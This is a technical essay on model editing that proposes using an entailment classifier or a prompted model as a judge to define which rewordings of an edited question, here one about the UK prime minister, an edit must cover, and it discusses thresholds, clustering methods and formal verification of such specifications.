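# Using language models and entailment classifiers to define which inputs a model edit must cover

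## Model edits, their scope, and why a judge is brought in

A language model learns facts from text collected before a certain date, and those facts don't update when the world changes. Model editing is the attempt to correct such a model with a small, targeted change instead of retraining it. A good edit changes the answer to one question, however it is worded, and leaves other answers unchanged. No formula lists all the wordings. One proposal is to have a second model, called a judge, decide which inputs ask that question, and to state any guarantee about the edit over every input the judge accepts.

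Suppose a model's training text ends in early 2026. When asked "Who is the UK prime minister?", it answers "Keir Starmer". That was correct until 20 July 2026, when Starmer gave his last speech in office (*Keir Starmer's final speech as Prime Minister*, 2026). Andy Burnham took office the same day, according to his official biography (*The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP*, 2026). He is the seventh British prime minister in a decade by Associated Press' count (*The Latest*, 2026), so this fact often goes out of date. The model's owner edits the model to answer "Andy Burnham".

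### What an edit should reach

The question is the edited input, $x_e$, and "Andy Burnham" is the target answer, $y_e$. An edit is a change to the trained model meant to produce $y_e$ on $x_e$ and to correct the model's answers to other inputs that should change as well. Much of the vocabulary comes from Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021). *Fast Model Editing at Scale* uses the same question, with Boris Johnson replacing Theresa May. An edit should be reliable, meaning that the edited model outputs $y_e$ on $x_e$. It should be local, so that answers to unrelated questions, such as which team Messi plays for, barely change. It should also generalize over the edit's equivalence neighborhood, the set of related inputs, each with its correct output, to which the change should carry over. "Who is the UK PM?" is one such input. The obvious method, a little more training on the one corrected example,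 tends to overfit and fail on both locality and generality.

That definition gives the equivalence neighborhood a role but doesn't specify which inputs belong to it. A year later, *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used a broader definition, in which the scope of an edit is the set of inputs whose true label the edit affects. Inputs in this set are in-scope, and all others are out-of-scope. In the Burnham example, "Where is Andy Burnham prime minister?" and "True or false: Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister" are both in scope, even though the right answers are now "the UK" and "false" rather than Burnham's name. An in-scope input counts as hard when answering it takes nontrivial reasoning from the edit, and an out-of-scope input counts as hard when it resembles the edited one, as "Who was the UK prime minister in 2025?" does.

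The true scope, written $M$ from here on, is the set of inputs whose answer should change with the edit, given what they mean. Its boundary is unclear even in this simple case. "Who is First Lord of the Treasury?" shares almost no words with the edited question, yet its answer has changed too. The prime minister usually holds that post, but not always, so the edit doesn't strictly imply the new answer. "Who leads the Labour Party?" is also a borderline case. Burnham won that post four days before he became prime minister, so the old answer is wrong for a closely connected reason, but an edit about the premiership doesn't entail the new one. Mitchell and colleagues concede in the 2022 paper that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous, and they rely instead on a dataset that supplies examples of inputs inside and outside the scope.

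Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, define the scope more logically, as every question-answer pair that the edit implies. Under this definition, several edits together can cover more than the same edits taken one at a time. For example, an edit naming the prime minister and another giving that person's birthplace together imply where the prime minister was born. Their check of an existing benchmark also suggests that a dataset is an unreliable substitute for $M$. In 128 samples from CounterFact, a widely used set of altered facts, human inspection found wrong labels on 12.5% of the in-scope examples and 36.9% of the out-of-scope ones.

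*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) still uses the early vocabulary, separating the edited input and its equivalence neighborhood from unrelated inputs. Most editing methods don't state explicitly where that boundary lies. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (2026) makes this criticism of systems that handle images as well as text.

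*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) treats where an edit should act as an "address problem", separate from writing the new fact into the model. Its editor, run on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with 839 to 1,301 edits at a time, gave the new answer to 95.5% to 99.9% of the original requests but only 21.7% to 47.2% of rewordings. In one of those models, the internal switch that turns an edit on had an average activation of 0.860 for original requests and 0.057 for rewordings, so most rewordings never triggered the edit. AlphaEdit, a rival method, had the opposite problem on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It carried edits over to 80% to 90% of rewordings but left only 33% to 58% of out-of-scope answers unchanged. These figures still give only a partial view of where an edit's scope ends, because the standard benchmarks that Singh (2026) tested in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing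 Benchmarks* contain no query for which ignoring the stored edit is correct.

### What a guarantee promises

All of those figures are averages over samples, whereas a provable guarantee starts from a specification, a precise statement of the form "for every $x$ in region $R$, the output is $y$". In the notation of *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), a specification is a pair $(\Phi_{in}, \Phi_{out})$, and a network $f$ meets it if and only if $f(x) \in \Phi_{out}$ for all $x \in \Phi_{in}$. A verifier is a program that either proves such a statement or finds an input that violates it, though some verifiers may stop without an answer. Provable repair computes the edit itself so that the specification is certain to hold afterwards.

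*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) shows how a program can check infinitely many inputs to a network built from straight-line pieces. The method cuts the input region, a polytope (a flat-sided solid in any number of dimensions), into parts on which the network is linear. A linear map sends a polytope into an allowed output polytope exactly when it sends every corner there, so the program only has to check the finitely many corners of each part.

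Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, proved that no finite, deterministic test that only looks at a model's outputs can certify that an edit has removed a behavior everywhere in a continuous region. Finitely many test points leave a gap somewhere, and three artificial neurons are enough to build a spike that fits inside the gap and is zero at every test point. A small model they built this way passed tests on a grid of 40,401 points, but a solver found an input on which the supposedly removed behavior survived. Ordinary training produced three more such cases among 160 small models.

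Text is discrete, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly. With a cap on length, there are finitely many possible inputs, so one could try them all in principle but not in practice.

However, the proof's value depends on $R$. If $R$ contains only $x_e$, almost any working edit meets the specification, but the proof doesn't cover "Who is the UK PM?". If $R$ contains every possible text, the model can meet the specification only by answering "Andy Burnham" even to questions about Messi. Uddin and colleagues note that a claim proved on one region also holds on every region inside it. Shrinking $R$ therefore never makes the proof harder, but it makes the guarantee cover fewer inputs. A reader who sees the word "guaranteed" without the definition of $R$ can't tell which inputs are covered.

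### Why the region is hard to write down for text

The most direct way to define an edit's scope is to list the inputs it must cover. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs text classifiers with a guarantee that the repaired model gives the right label on each sample in a repair list and keeps its label on each sample in a second list. It describes the well-known knowledge editors, including that of Mitchell and colleagues (2021), as heuristic and without formal guarantees. For the prime minister edit, somebody would have to compile the list, and it would leave out any wording they didn't think of. Dreyer and Marcu (2012) built *HyTER*, a tool for compactly encoding all the correct translations of a sentence, and found that naturally occurring sentences have billions of them, all rewordings of one another. A six-word question surely has fewer rewordings, but misspellings, other languages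 and chatty preambles ("my daughter has a quiz tomorrow...") increase the number of inputs to list.

A rule that generates the wordings instead, for example by replacing any word with a synonym, would produce some with the wrong meaning, because words can have several senses. "Minister" can also mean a member of the clergy, so a rule that ignores the difference would turn the question into one about the UK's "prime pastor". Chiang and Lee measured how often this happens in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022). They examined 26,600 word swaps made by a method that uses WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms by sense. Only 20.2% of the swaps matched the sense the word had in its sentence, and 75.4% used a synonym of some other sense. Rules that take their candidates from a model did worse. Among 30 candidates per word, the best of three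 such rules offered an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense. These methods come from research on attacking text classifiers, where a bad swap may do the attacker no harm. In a specification, each bad swap creates an input for which the proof requires the wrong answer. A substitution rule is also too narrow, because no sequence of one-word swaps turns "Who is the UK prime minister?" into "Who runs the government in London these days?"

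The remaining candidate is a distance, which verifiers handle best. A model represents each text as a list of numbers, its embedding, and $R$ could be every point within some radius of the embedding of $x_e$. Hsu and colleagues supply such a radius around each repaired sample. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, explain why it is hard to say which sentences such a region covers. Usually only a tiny fraction of its points correspond to any valid sentence, and the embedding can't be run backwards to find those sentences. The region may also include sentences that the edit should not cover. When the language model Vicuna rephrased a user's question about whether the user was chatting to a human, it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If the embedding of that sentence falls inside a verified region, the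 proof guarantees that the model will wrongly treat it like the original. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between the geometric region and the sentences it should stand for the embedding gap.

Certified regions can also be too small to contain a second sentence. In the largest model that Uddin and colleagues certified, the smallest swap of a single token (a word or piece of a word) moved the embedding by 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius. At that ratio, the certified region around "Who is the UK prime minister?" would not even contain "Who is the UK PM?". Their model is tiny, and the ratio may well differ in other models, but they too don't treat the radius as a claim about changed prompts.

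### Letting a judge draw the region

People who couldn't write a rule for sameness of meaning can still recognize it when they see two sentences side by side, and language models now do this tolerably well. The proposal is to use recognition in place of description. A judge $J$ is a model that takes two texts and outputs yes or no on whether they mean the same or concern the same matter. It might be an entailment classifier, which labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction (two texts then count as equivalent when each entails the other), or a general language model with a suitable prompt. The judged region, also known as the semantic neighborhood, is everything it accepts:

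$$R_J = \{x : J(x_e, x) = \text{yes}\}$$

and the specification for the edited model $f'$ becomes: for every $x$, if $J(x_e, x) = \text{yes}$, then $f'(x) = y_e$.

Using a trained network as part of a specification is an older idea. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) considers a network that turns camera images into driving commands and should respond properly to stop signs. Defining in logic what a stop sign looks like, in every position, shape and color, is infeasible. The method instead trains a second network to recognize stop signs, so the required behavior can be written as a simple constraint on the inputs and outputs of the two networks. The second network needs different training data from the first, or the two may share systematic errors. Two language models trained on much the same web text won't easily meet this requirement.

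The judge makes the region definite. The proofs of Uddin and colleagues assume what they call a decidable specification, meaning that some program can settle whether the behavior is right, as it can for modular arithmetic. They acknowledge that real harmful capabilities often have no such program, and $M$ has none either. But $J$ is itself a program. With its weights, prompt and threshold fixed and no random sampling, it should return the same verdict on the same pair every time, so anyone can run it to check whether "Who runs the government in London these days?" falls under the guarantee. However, $R_J$ is defined by the judge's verdicts, so it matches $M$ only where those verdicts are right.

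The wording of the judge's question also affects whether a single target answer is enough. One target works if the judge tests whether inputs have the same meaning. A judge that tests whether they concern the same matter should also accept "True or false: Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister", for which "Andy Burnham" is the wrong output. The specification would then need a separate target for each input and a way to supply those targets. Testing only for sameness of meaning avoids this problem, but it leaves a good part of $M$ outside the guarantee from the start.

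Two questions remain. The first is whether the edited model behaves as specified on all of $R_J$. This question is about two programs, so a verifier or a test can address it without anyone considering what the sentences mean. The second is whether $R_J$ is the right set. No proof about the two programs can answer that, because it depends on comparing the judge's verdicts with what the sentences mean. If the judge rejects "Who's the PM of Britain atm?", a proof over $R_J$ remains valid while the model goes on answering "Keir Starmer". If the judge accepts "Who was the UK prime minister at the start of 2026?", the proof is still valid, but it certifies that the edited model gets that question wrong.

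## How a judge's verdicts become a region of inputs

The definition of $R_J$ assumes a judge that outputs yes or no, but an entailment classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis, in that order, and returns three probabilities, one for each label. Turning these probabilities into a set of inputs requires several choices, and those choices determine which questions about the prime minister the guarantee covers.

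### From three probabilities to a verdict

In this field, a premise entails a hypothesis if someone who accepted the premise would reasonably judge the hypothesis to be true, which is a looser standard than in logic. In an example from *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo, 2026), "A blonde woman is walking" entails "A person is walking". The second sentence doesn't entail the first, because the person might be a man. A symmetric measure, such as the usual similarity score between two embeddings, can't represent this difference in direction.

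The classifier's language model processes the pair, and a final layer produces three raw scores, one each for entailment, neutral and contradiction. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, raw scores of 3, 1 and −1 become about 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used bidirectional entailment, the test in which each text has to entail the other, to group a language model's answers to a question by meaning. Their classifier ran twice on each pair, with the order swapped, and the pair passed only if "entailment" was the label both times. If the label is simply the most probable of the three, this is a weak demand, since entailment can come first with a probability barely above a third. A specification can instead set its own threshold $\tau$. Writing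 $p(a \to b)$ for the probability that $a$ entails $b$, the region is

$$R_\tau = \{x : \min\big(p(x_e \to x),\; p(x \to x_e)\big) \ge \tau\}.$$

Raising $\tau$ can only remove inputs, so a proof at $\tau = 0.5$ also covers the region at $\tau = 0.9$.

Taking the smaller of the two probabilities is one of several ways to combine them. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a score that averages the two directions. *Machine Translation Evaluation Using Bi-directional Entailment* (Khobragade, Patel and colleagues, 2019) converts each probability $P$ to odds, $P/(1-P)$, and multiplies the two. These rules can give very different results when only one sentence entails the other. For example, "Andy Burnham is the UK prime minister" entails "Andy Burnham is a member of the UK government", but not the other way round.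 Suppose a classifier gives 0.99 for the valid direction and 0.45, which is too high, for the other. The minimum is 0.45 and the average is 0.72. The product of the odds is 99 × 0.82, or 81, the same as for a pair with 0.90 in both directions.

Khobragade and colleagues were grading translations, where partial credit makes sense. Some pairs had entailment in only one direction, mostly because one text was more general, and they thought the resulting low score was sometimes too harsh. For a model edit, a more general text also covers inputs that the edit should not change, so taking the minimum of the two directions' scores looks like the better rule.

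### Prompted models and paraphrase scores

A general language model can do the same job with a suitable prompt. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measured entailment with both dedicated classifiers and general-purpose models. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) prints the whole prompt for its judge, a small open-weight model called Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The prompt presents two responses to the same question, asks whether response A logically entails response B, and allows only "Yes" or "No". A second query swaps A and B, and the pair passes if both queries return "Yes".

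This setup has no explicit threshold, so the wording of the prompt has to determine how strict the judge is. Liao and colleagues instruct the model to ignore differences in wording or level of detail and to compare core claims. The entailment test used by Farquhar and colleagues did separate answers by level of detail. Asked when a broadcaster's digital service launched, a model sometimes gave the year and sometimes the exact date, and the test put those answers into separate groups. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the difference was probably irrelevant in that context. For the prime minister edit, ignoring detail would be the riskier mistake. "Who was UK prime minister in 2026?" adds only a year and a change of tense to the edited question, but two people held the post that year.

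*Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses a third kind of judge, which scores how likely one sentence is as a paraphrase of another rather than testing for entailment. Its paraphrasing model translates a sentence $x$ into other languages (Portuguese and French in the experiments) and then back into English, and $P(x' \mid x)$ is the probability that the result is $x'$. The rationale, according to Nie (2019) in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, is that two English strings with the same French translation presumably have the same meaning.

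The raw probability isn't comparable from one sentence to another. If a question has ten equally good wordings, counting itself, each gets a probability of 0.1. If it has two, each gets 0.5, though the paraphrases are no better. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability that the sentence comes back unchanged:

$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

Both of those questions now give their paraphrases a score of 1. The judge accepts $x'$ when $S(x, x') \ge \tau$. To set $\tau$, Ribeiro and colleagues had crowd workers judge pairs for equivalence and chose the threshold that best separated the equivalent pairs from the rest. This threshold was 0.0008, so a paraphrase passes even if it is 1,250 times less likely than the original sentence. The value is specific to their translation models and would mean little with others.

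Their examples also show how much the acceptability of a rewording depends on its purpose. For a system that answers questions about a picture, they treat "What color is it?" as a usable rewording of "What color is the tray?", since the picture supplies some of what the pronoun leaves out. The prime minister question has no picture, so "Who is it?" would be useless as a rewording. Nie also points out that paraphrasing by translation changes sentences only locally, while people reword more freely. The score would probably be high for "Who's the prime minister of the UK?" and very low for "Who runs the government in London these days?"

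### Comparing questions

The paraphrase score has one large advantage for this purpose, because it works on questions as they stand. Entailment can't be applied directly to a question like "Who is the UK prime minister?", which is neither true nor false and so can't be entailed by any premise.

Kuhn and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with one-word answers. "Paris." isn't a statement on its own, so it doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris." They put the same question in front of each answer and compared the longer texts. An edit can use this method with the answer fixed at $y_e$ and the question varying, so that the classifier compares "Andy Burnham is the UK prime minister" with "Andy Burnham runs the government in London these days".

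The statement made from each question should contain the edit's target answer, even if that answer is wrong for the question. "Where is Andy Burnham prime minister?" then becomes "Andy Burnham is prime minister in Andy Burnham", which is nonsense that a decent classifier should reject. With the question's own correct answer, the statement would be "Andy Burnham is prime minister in the UK". This is equivalent to the edited statement and no longer shows which part the question asked for, so the judge would accept a question to which "Andy Burnham" is the wrong output. Using the target answer also handles dates, since "Andy Burnham was the UK prime minister at the start of 2026" doesn't follow from his being prime minister now.

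The converter has to discard chatty preambles before it writes the statement. If it turns "My daughter has a quiz tomorrow, who's the UK prime minister?" into a statement that mentions the daughter, the long statement entails the short one but not the reverse, so the input drops out of the region. The converter will usually be a language model too, and its mistakes become mistakes of the judge.

The other method is to keep the questions as they are and prompt a model to judge whether they have the same answer. This is simpler, but it tests a different relation from entailment.

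### Same meaning, same answer, same topic

Two questions can have the same meaning, the same answer, or only the same topic, and each of these relations is looser than the one before. The table applies each relation to the edited question, as of late 2026, and shows the result next to the true scope $M$.

| Input | Same meaning | Same answer | Same topic | In $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who heads the British government? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
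| Who leads the Labour Party? | no | yes | yes | borderline |
| Who was mayor of Greater Manchester in 2020? | no | yes | doubtful | no |
| True or false: Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister | no | no | yes | yes |
| Who was UK prime minister at the start of 2026? | no | no | yes | no |

None of the three columns matches $M$. A same-meaning judge leaves out the true-or-false question. A same-topic judge accepts it, but also accepts the question about the start of 2026, whose answer should not change. It would also accept "When did Keir Starmer announce his resignation?", whose answer is 22 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UK Will Have Its Seventh Prime Minister in a Decade* (2026). The relations don't nest perfectly either, because two questions can share an answer by coincidence, as the mayoral question shows. Nie makes a related point about equivalence in general,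 that two sentences may have the same effect on a task without being synonymous.

Having the same answer is an appealing criterion for grouping inputs when a specification has a single target. If the judge is right, "Andy Burnham" is the correct output for every input in the region, so the proof never requires the model to give a false answer. The criterion has two problems.

First, the same-answer relation changes with the news. In the four days when Burnham led Labour but Starmer was still prime minister, "Who leads the Labour Party?" and the edited question had different answers. "Whom did the King appoint as prime minister on 20 July 2026?" now has the same answer as the edited question, Burnham (Knox, 2026, *Andy Burnham appointed Britain's new prime minister*). When he leaves office, the answer to the edited question will change, but the answer to the dated question will still be Burnham.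 A guarantee over same-answer inputs therefore needs a date.

The second problem is that the judge needs the correct answers. If its training text also ends in early 2026 and nobody supplies the new fact, it would answer the edited question with "Keir Starmer". It would therefore accept "Who was UK prime minister at the start of 2026?", which has the same answer, and the proof would require the edited model to get that question wrong. A judge that compares meanings is less prone to this error because it can match "Who's the PM?" to the edited question without the new fact.

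On balance, sameness of meaning is the easiest relation to defend for a specification with one target answer. Its region is narrow, but the boundary doesn't move when facts about the world change, such as who holds an office.

### A chain of small rewordings

Sameness of meaning ought to be an equivalence relation. Kuhn and colleagues set out the three requirements. Every text is equivalent to itself (reflexivity). If $a$ is equivalent to $b$, then $b$ is equivalent to $a$ (symmetry). If $a$ is equivalent to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, then $a$ is equivalent to $c$ (transitivity). Such a relation divides all texts into separate classes, one for each meaning, and the class containing $x_e$ would be the obvious region for an edit to cover.

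A judge's verdicts needn't obey these rules. Symmetry is the easiest to repair. Swapping the two texts doesn't change the minimum, the average or the product of odds. A prompted model that sees the pair in only one order may give a different verdict in the other, so it is worth asking twice, as Liao and colleagues do. The score of Ribeiro and colleagues isn't symmetric, because both of its probabilities start from $x$, so a specification that uses it has to state which text comes first.

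Transitivity is harder. Take this sequence of questions:

0. Who is the UK prime minister?
1. Who is the head of the UK government?
2. Who runs the UK government?
3. Who runs the UK?
4. Who runs Britain?
5. Who has power in Britain?
6. Who has most power in Britain?

Each step is small, and some journalists take several of them. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the prime minister as the head of the UK government. *UK Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (Petrov, 2026), published on 24 October, answers the question of who runs the UK with "Prime Minister Andy Burnham". But question 6 is no longer about an office. A prime minister stays in power only while enough of Parliament supports them, as the Council on Foreign Relations also notes, so "Parliament" is a reasonable answer. Someone else might name the Treasury or the bond market. If the region includes question 6, the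 model must treat a matter of opinion as settled to satisfy the proof.

Poor judges only partly explain this. A transitive judge must either accept all seven questions in such a chain or separate two neighbors that most people would call the same question. A judge that accepts every neighboring pair but rejects the pair at the ends breaks transitivity, even though each of its verdicts is sensible on its own.

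### Three ways to form the set

When the judge's verdicts on pairs are not transitive, they do not determine which texts belong together, so the choice of grouping method matters. $R_J$ uses direct matching, which accepts exactly those inputs that the judge matches to $x_e$ itself.

Greedy clustering takes texts one at a time, compares each with a representative of every existing group, and starts a new group if nothing matches. Kuhn and colleagues compare only one member per group, which they justify by transitivity. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (Ma and Yang, 2025) compares each new text with the first member of a group in both directions. Using one representative per group can save many comparisons, since comparing every pair among $n$ texts takes $n(n-1)/2$.

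The third method links every two texts that the judge accepts as a pair, then groups all texts connected by any path of links. Liao and colleagues use these groups, which are called connected components.

Suppose the judge's score for two questions in the chain is 1 minus 0.07 for each step between them, and the threshold is 0.8. Questions two steps apart then pass with a score of 0.86, but those three steps apart score 0.79 and fail.

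| Method | Questions grouped with the edited one |
|---|---|
| Direct matching | 0, 1, 2 |
| Greedy, question 0 arrives first | 0, 1, 2 |
| Greedy, question 2 arrives first | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Greedy, question 3 arrives first | 0 alone |
| Connected components | all seven |

The judge is the same in every row. In the greedy rows, the remaining questions arrive in numerical order, and each joins the oldest group it matches. In the last greedy row, question 3 starts a group, and question 0 starts another because it doesn't match the first. Questions 1 and 2 then join the older group because they are close enough to question 3. This leaves question 0, the edited question, alone in its group, so the guarantee doesn't even cover "Who is the head of the UK government?"

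Liao and colleagues tested how much chaining matters with real verdicts while looking for vision-language models whose answers about sensitive topics departed from those of other models. Their method flagged 142 cases with connected components and 138 with a stricter mutual-entailment rule, and nine of the ten highest-scoring cases stayed in the top ten. They conclude that chaining mainly affects marginal cases. That is reassuring for their purpose, but each of their pools held about 60 responses to one question about one image. A specification covers every text the judge would accept, including intermediate wordings that no one sampled, so chains have far more opportunities to form.

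*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) instead adds a factual claim to a group if the claim and any one member entail each other. To save time, it tests entailment only between claims whose embeddings are most similar. Because a group's meaning can drift as claims are added, a second algorithm breaks up the larger groups. This may well be sensible for sorting a finished collection, but the boundary of an edit's guarantee would then depend on the second algorithm and on whatever else is in the collection.

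Connected components share that last weakness. Adding one new wording to a pool can join two separate groups, so an old question can enter the region even if the judge and the question stay the same. If the pool contained all possible texts, deciding whether one input belongs would mean searching for a chain of any length through wordings that nobody has written down. Direct matching only requires running the judge on one pair, in both directions, so it is the only one of the three methods that suits a specification without modification.

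This rule excludes any wording that the judge can't connect to $x_e$ in one step, even if it is a fair paraphrase. The model's owner could include more paraphrases by approving a few anchor questions by hand, such as "Who is the UK prime minister?" and "Who is the head of the UK government?", and accepting any input that matches at least one of them. This would still limit drift to one step from a question that a person has read.

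### What the specification has to fix

Even with direct matching, the region is definite only while the judge stays the same, which the model owner may not control. *Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham et al., 2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, to decide entailment. Its provider can update or withdraw it, and after that nobody can recompute the region. The study cached its verdicts, which preserves the results for pairs already judged but leaves any new input undecided. A judge whose weights anyone can download and archive is safer.

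Changing the judge may matter more in a specification than in an audit. In an audit with three different entailment judges, Liao and colleagues found that the number of flagged cases varied by fewer than ten, and at least nine of the top ten stayed the same. A few changed verdicts have little effect on totals like these, but in a specification, each one adds or removes an input for which the proof requires a particular answer.

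The converter that turns questions into statements needs to be held constant, along with the prompt and the threshold. A prompted judge also needs a rule for replies that are neither "Yes" nor "No". Rounding is a smaller problem. It can make the same weights give slightly different probabilities on different hardware, which is enough to flip the verdict on a pair exactly at the threshold. Keeping the software and numerical precision the same should prevent most of these flips.

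Context is the easiest item to forget. "And who is it now?" has no clear meaning by itself, but after a conversation about Starmer's time in Downing Street it is the edited question. The specification must therefore state whether an input is a single message or the whole conversation, and the judge must receive the same text as the edited model. The date is also part of the context. In October 2026, "Who is the UK prime minister this month?" meant the same as "Who is the UK prime minister?" A few years later, the October question becomes "Who was UK prime minister in October 2026?", which is about history. Without a stated date, the judge can only guess whether a question is about the current prime minister or a
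past one.

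## Proving or testing that an edit holds on the judged region

After choosing a judge, a threshold and a date, the model's owner still has to show that the edited model $f'$ answers "Andy Burnham" on every input in $R_J$. A verifier could try to prove this for the whole region at once, with the judge as part of the specification. That would be the strongest result, but so far the method works only for small networks. The owner could instead list some of the inputs that the judge accepts and compute an edit that provably works on each of them, or draw accepted inputs at random and bound how often the edit fails. Both alternatives are practical for much larger models but give weaker guarantees.

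### Putting the judge inside the specification

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider use the term "specification network" for a trained network that forms part of a property. In the stop-sign example, $f$ is the driving network, and the specification network $g$ outputs yes if it detects a stop sign. Their language for such properties, NeSAL, has three parts: a condition on the inputs, the computations of the networks, and a condition on the outputs. The stop-sign rule becomes

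$$\{x_1 = x_2\}\quad y_1 \leftarrow f(x_1) \,\wedge\, y_2 \leftarrow g(x_2)\quad \{y_2 = \text{yes} \rightarrow y_1 = \text{decelerate}\}.$$

The condition on the left ensures that both networks receive the same image. The specification for the edit replaces $f$ with the edited model $f'$, $g$ with the judge, and "decelerate" with "Andy Burnham".

A program can't run the two networks on every possible image, so the method translates them into constraints. Each neuron $v$ gets a variable $X_v$ for its output, and a constraint forces $X_v$ to equal what the neuron would compute from the layer before it. The networks in the experiments use ReLU neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With a helper variable $Y_v$ for the sum, and leaving out the constant term, the constraint is

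$$Y_v = \sum_u w_{uv} X_u, \qquad (Y_v \le 0 \rightarrow X_v = 0) \,\wedge\, (Y_v > 0 \rightarrow X_v = Y_v).$$

The constraints for all the neurons in $f$ together form a formula $\varphi_f$. An assignment of values satisfies $\varphi_f$ exactly when it matches a real run of the network. The formula $\varphi_g$ is defined the same way for $g$.

The property holds if every assignment that satisfies the input condition, $\varphi_f$ and $\varphi_g$ also satisfies the output condition. Constraint solvers are built to look for one satisfying assignment, so the method gives the solver the negation:

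$$\varphi_{pre} \,\wedge\, \varphi_f \,\wedge\, \varphi_g \,\wedge\, \neg\varphi_{post}.$$

In the example, this formula describes an image that $g$ classifies as containing a stop sign and for which $f$ doesn't brake. If the solver shows that no image satisfies the formula, the property is proved. If it finds a satisfying assignment, the values of the input variables give a counterexample. The solver treats both networks as parts of one large set of constraints, so Xie and colleagues could build their prototype on an existing verifier, Marabou, without substantial changes to its core.

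They tried three properties on two collections of small images, handwritten digits and German traffic signs. The first is a simpler version of the stop-sign rule: if a specification network detects a given class of image, the checked network must output that class. The second uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. Autoencoders tend to reconstruct familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a small reconstruction error suggests that an image resembles the training data. Whenever the error is small, the checked network must classify the image with high confidence. The third property requires two networks to give nearly the same outputs on every input. In the table, the numbers in parentheses are the numbers of hidden neurons in the checked network and in the specification network.

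| Property | Tasks | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected class is the output class | 100 | refuted, one timeout (30, 30) | proved (36, 15) |
| Confident on familiar images | 2,000 | refuted (10, 10) | refuted (10, 10) |
| Two networks nearly agree | 100 | refuted (60, 60) | refuted (105, 105) |

The 2,200 tasks include five repeats with different networks. To keep the tasks tractable, Xie and colleagues shrank the traffic signs to 16 × 16 pixels throughout, and the digits from 28 × 28 to 14 × 14 for the autoencoder property. They ran everything on a Mac with 8 GB of memory and allowed 30 minutes per task. The solver nearly always finished, but only the 50 traffic-sign tasks in the first row ended in a proof, which Xie and colleagues believe is because of the signs' low resolution. The small number of proofs is less discouraging given that nobody had trained the networks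 to satisfy any of these properties.

A proof of this form can also succeed because the judge never outputs yes, in which case "If the judge outputs yes, the answer is Burnham" is true of any model. Anyone relying on such a proof should check that the judge accepts the edited question itself, and then that it accepts a reasonable number of real rewordings.

### Counterexamples that the judge misreads

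Counterexamples need similar care because a solver can return unrealistic inputs. When Xie and colleagues dropped the autoencoder from the second property, the solver could search all possible images. Its counterexamples for the digit networks were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. The counterexamples they show with the autoencoder restored look far more like digits. A judge should help in the same way by keeping the search near the edited question and away from random strings.

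The solver can return any input that satisfies the constraints, including one the judge misclassifies. Suppose the judge mistakenly accepts "Who was the UK prime minister at the start of 2026?" and the edited model answers "Keir Starmer". This is a valid counterexample to the specification, even though the answer is correct. The judge may also accept a meaningless string of words, which has no right answer. Trained networks usually make some such mistakes, and a solver that searches the whole input space is well suited to finding them.

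A person has to read each counterexample to see whether it's a fair rewording of the edited question. If it is, the edit needs more work; otherwise, the judge misclassified it. Automatically adding every counterexample to the repair list would train the model to give wrong answers wherever the judge was wrong.

Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply specification networks as references. For model edits, a public judge would at least let different owners state guarantees over regions defined in the same way, and people could pool the mistakes they found in the judge.

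### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Until recently, the standard format for verification tasks, VNN-LIB, could refer to only one network at a time, so a judge and an edited model could not appear in the same specification. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) criticized this limit in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. (They also list NeSAL as having no implementation, which overlooks the Marabou prototype.) Version 2.0 of the format removed the limit, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, and every benchmark in the competition's main track came with a version in the new format.

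Some benchmarks had already worked around the old limit by joining two networks into one. In one, a generative network distorts an image of a digit, and a classifier classifies the result. The task is to prove that the classifier is right on every image the generator can produce from a small region of its inputs. Here too, a trained network defines the covered images, but by producing them rather than accepting or rejecting them. These joined networks have 342,000 to 855,000 parameters.

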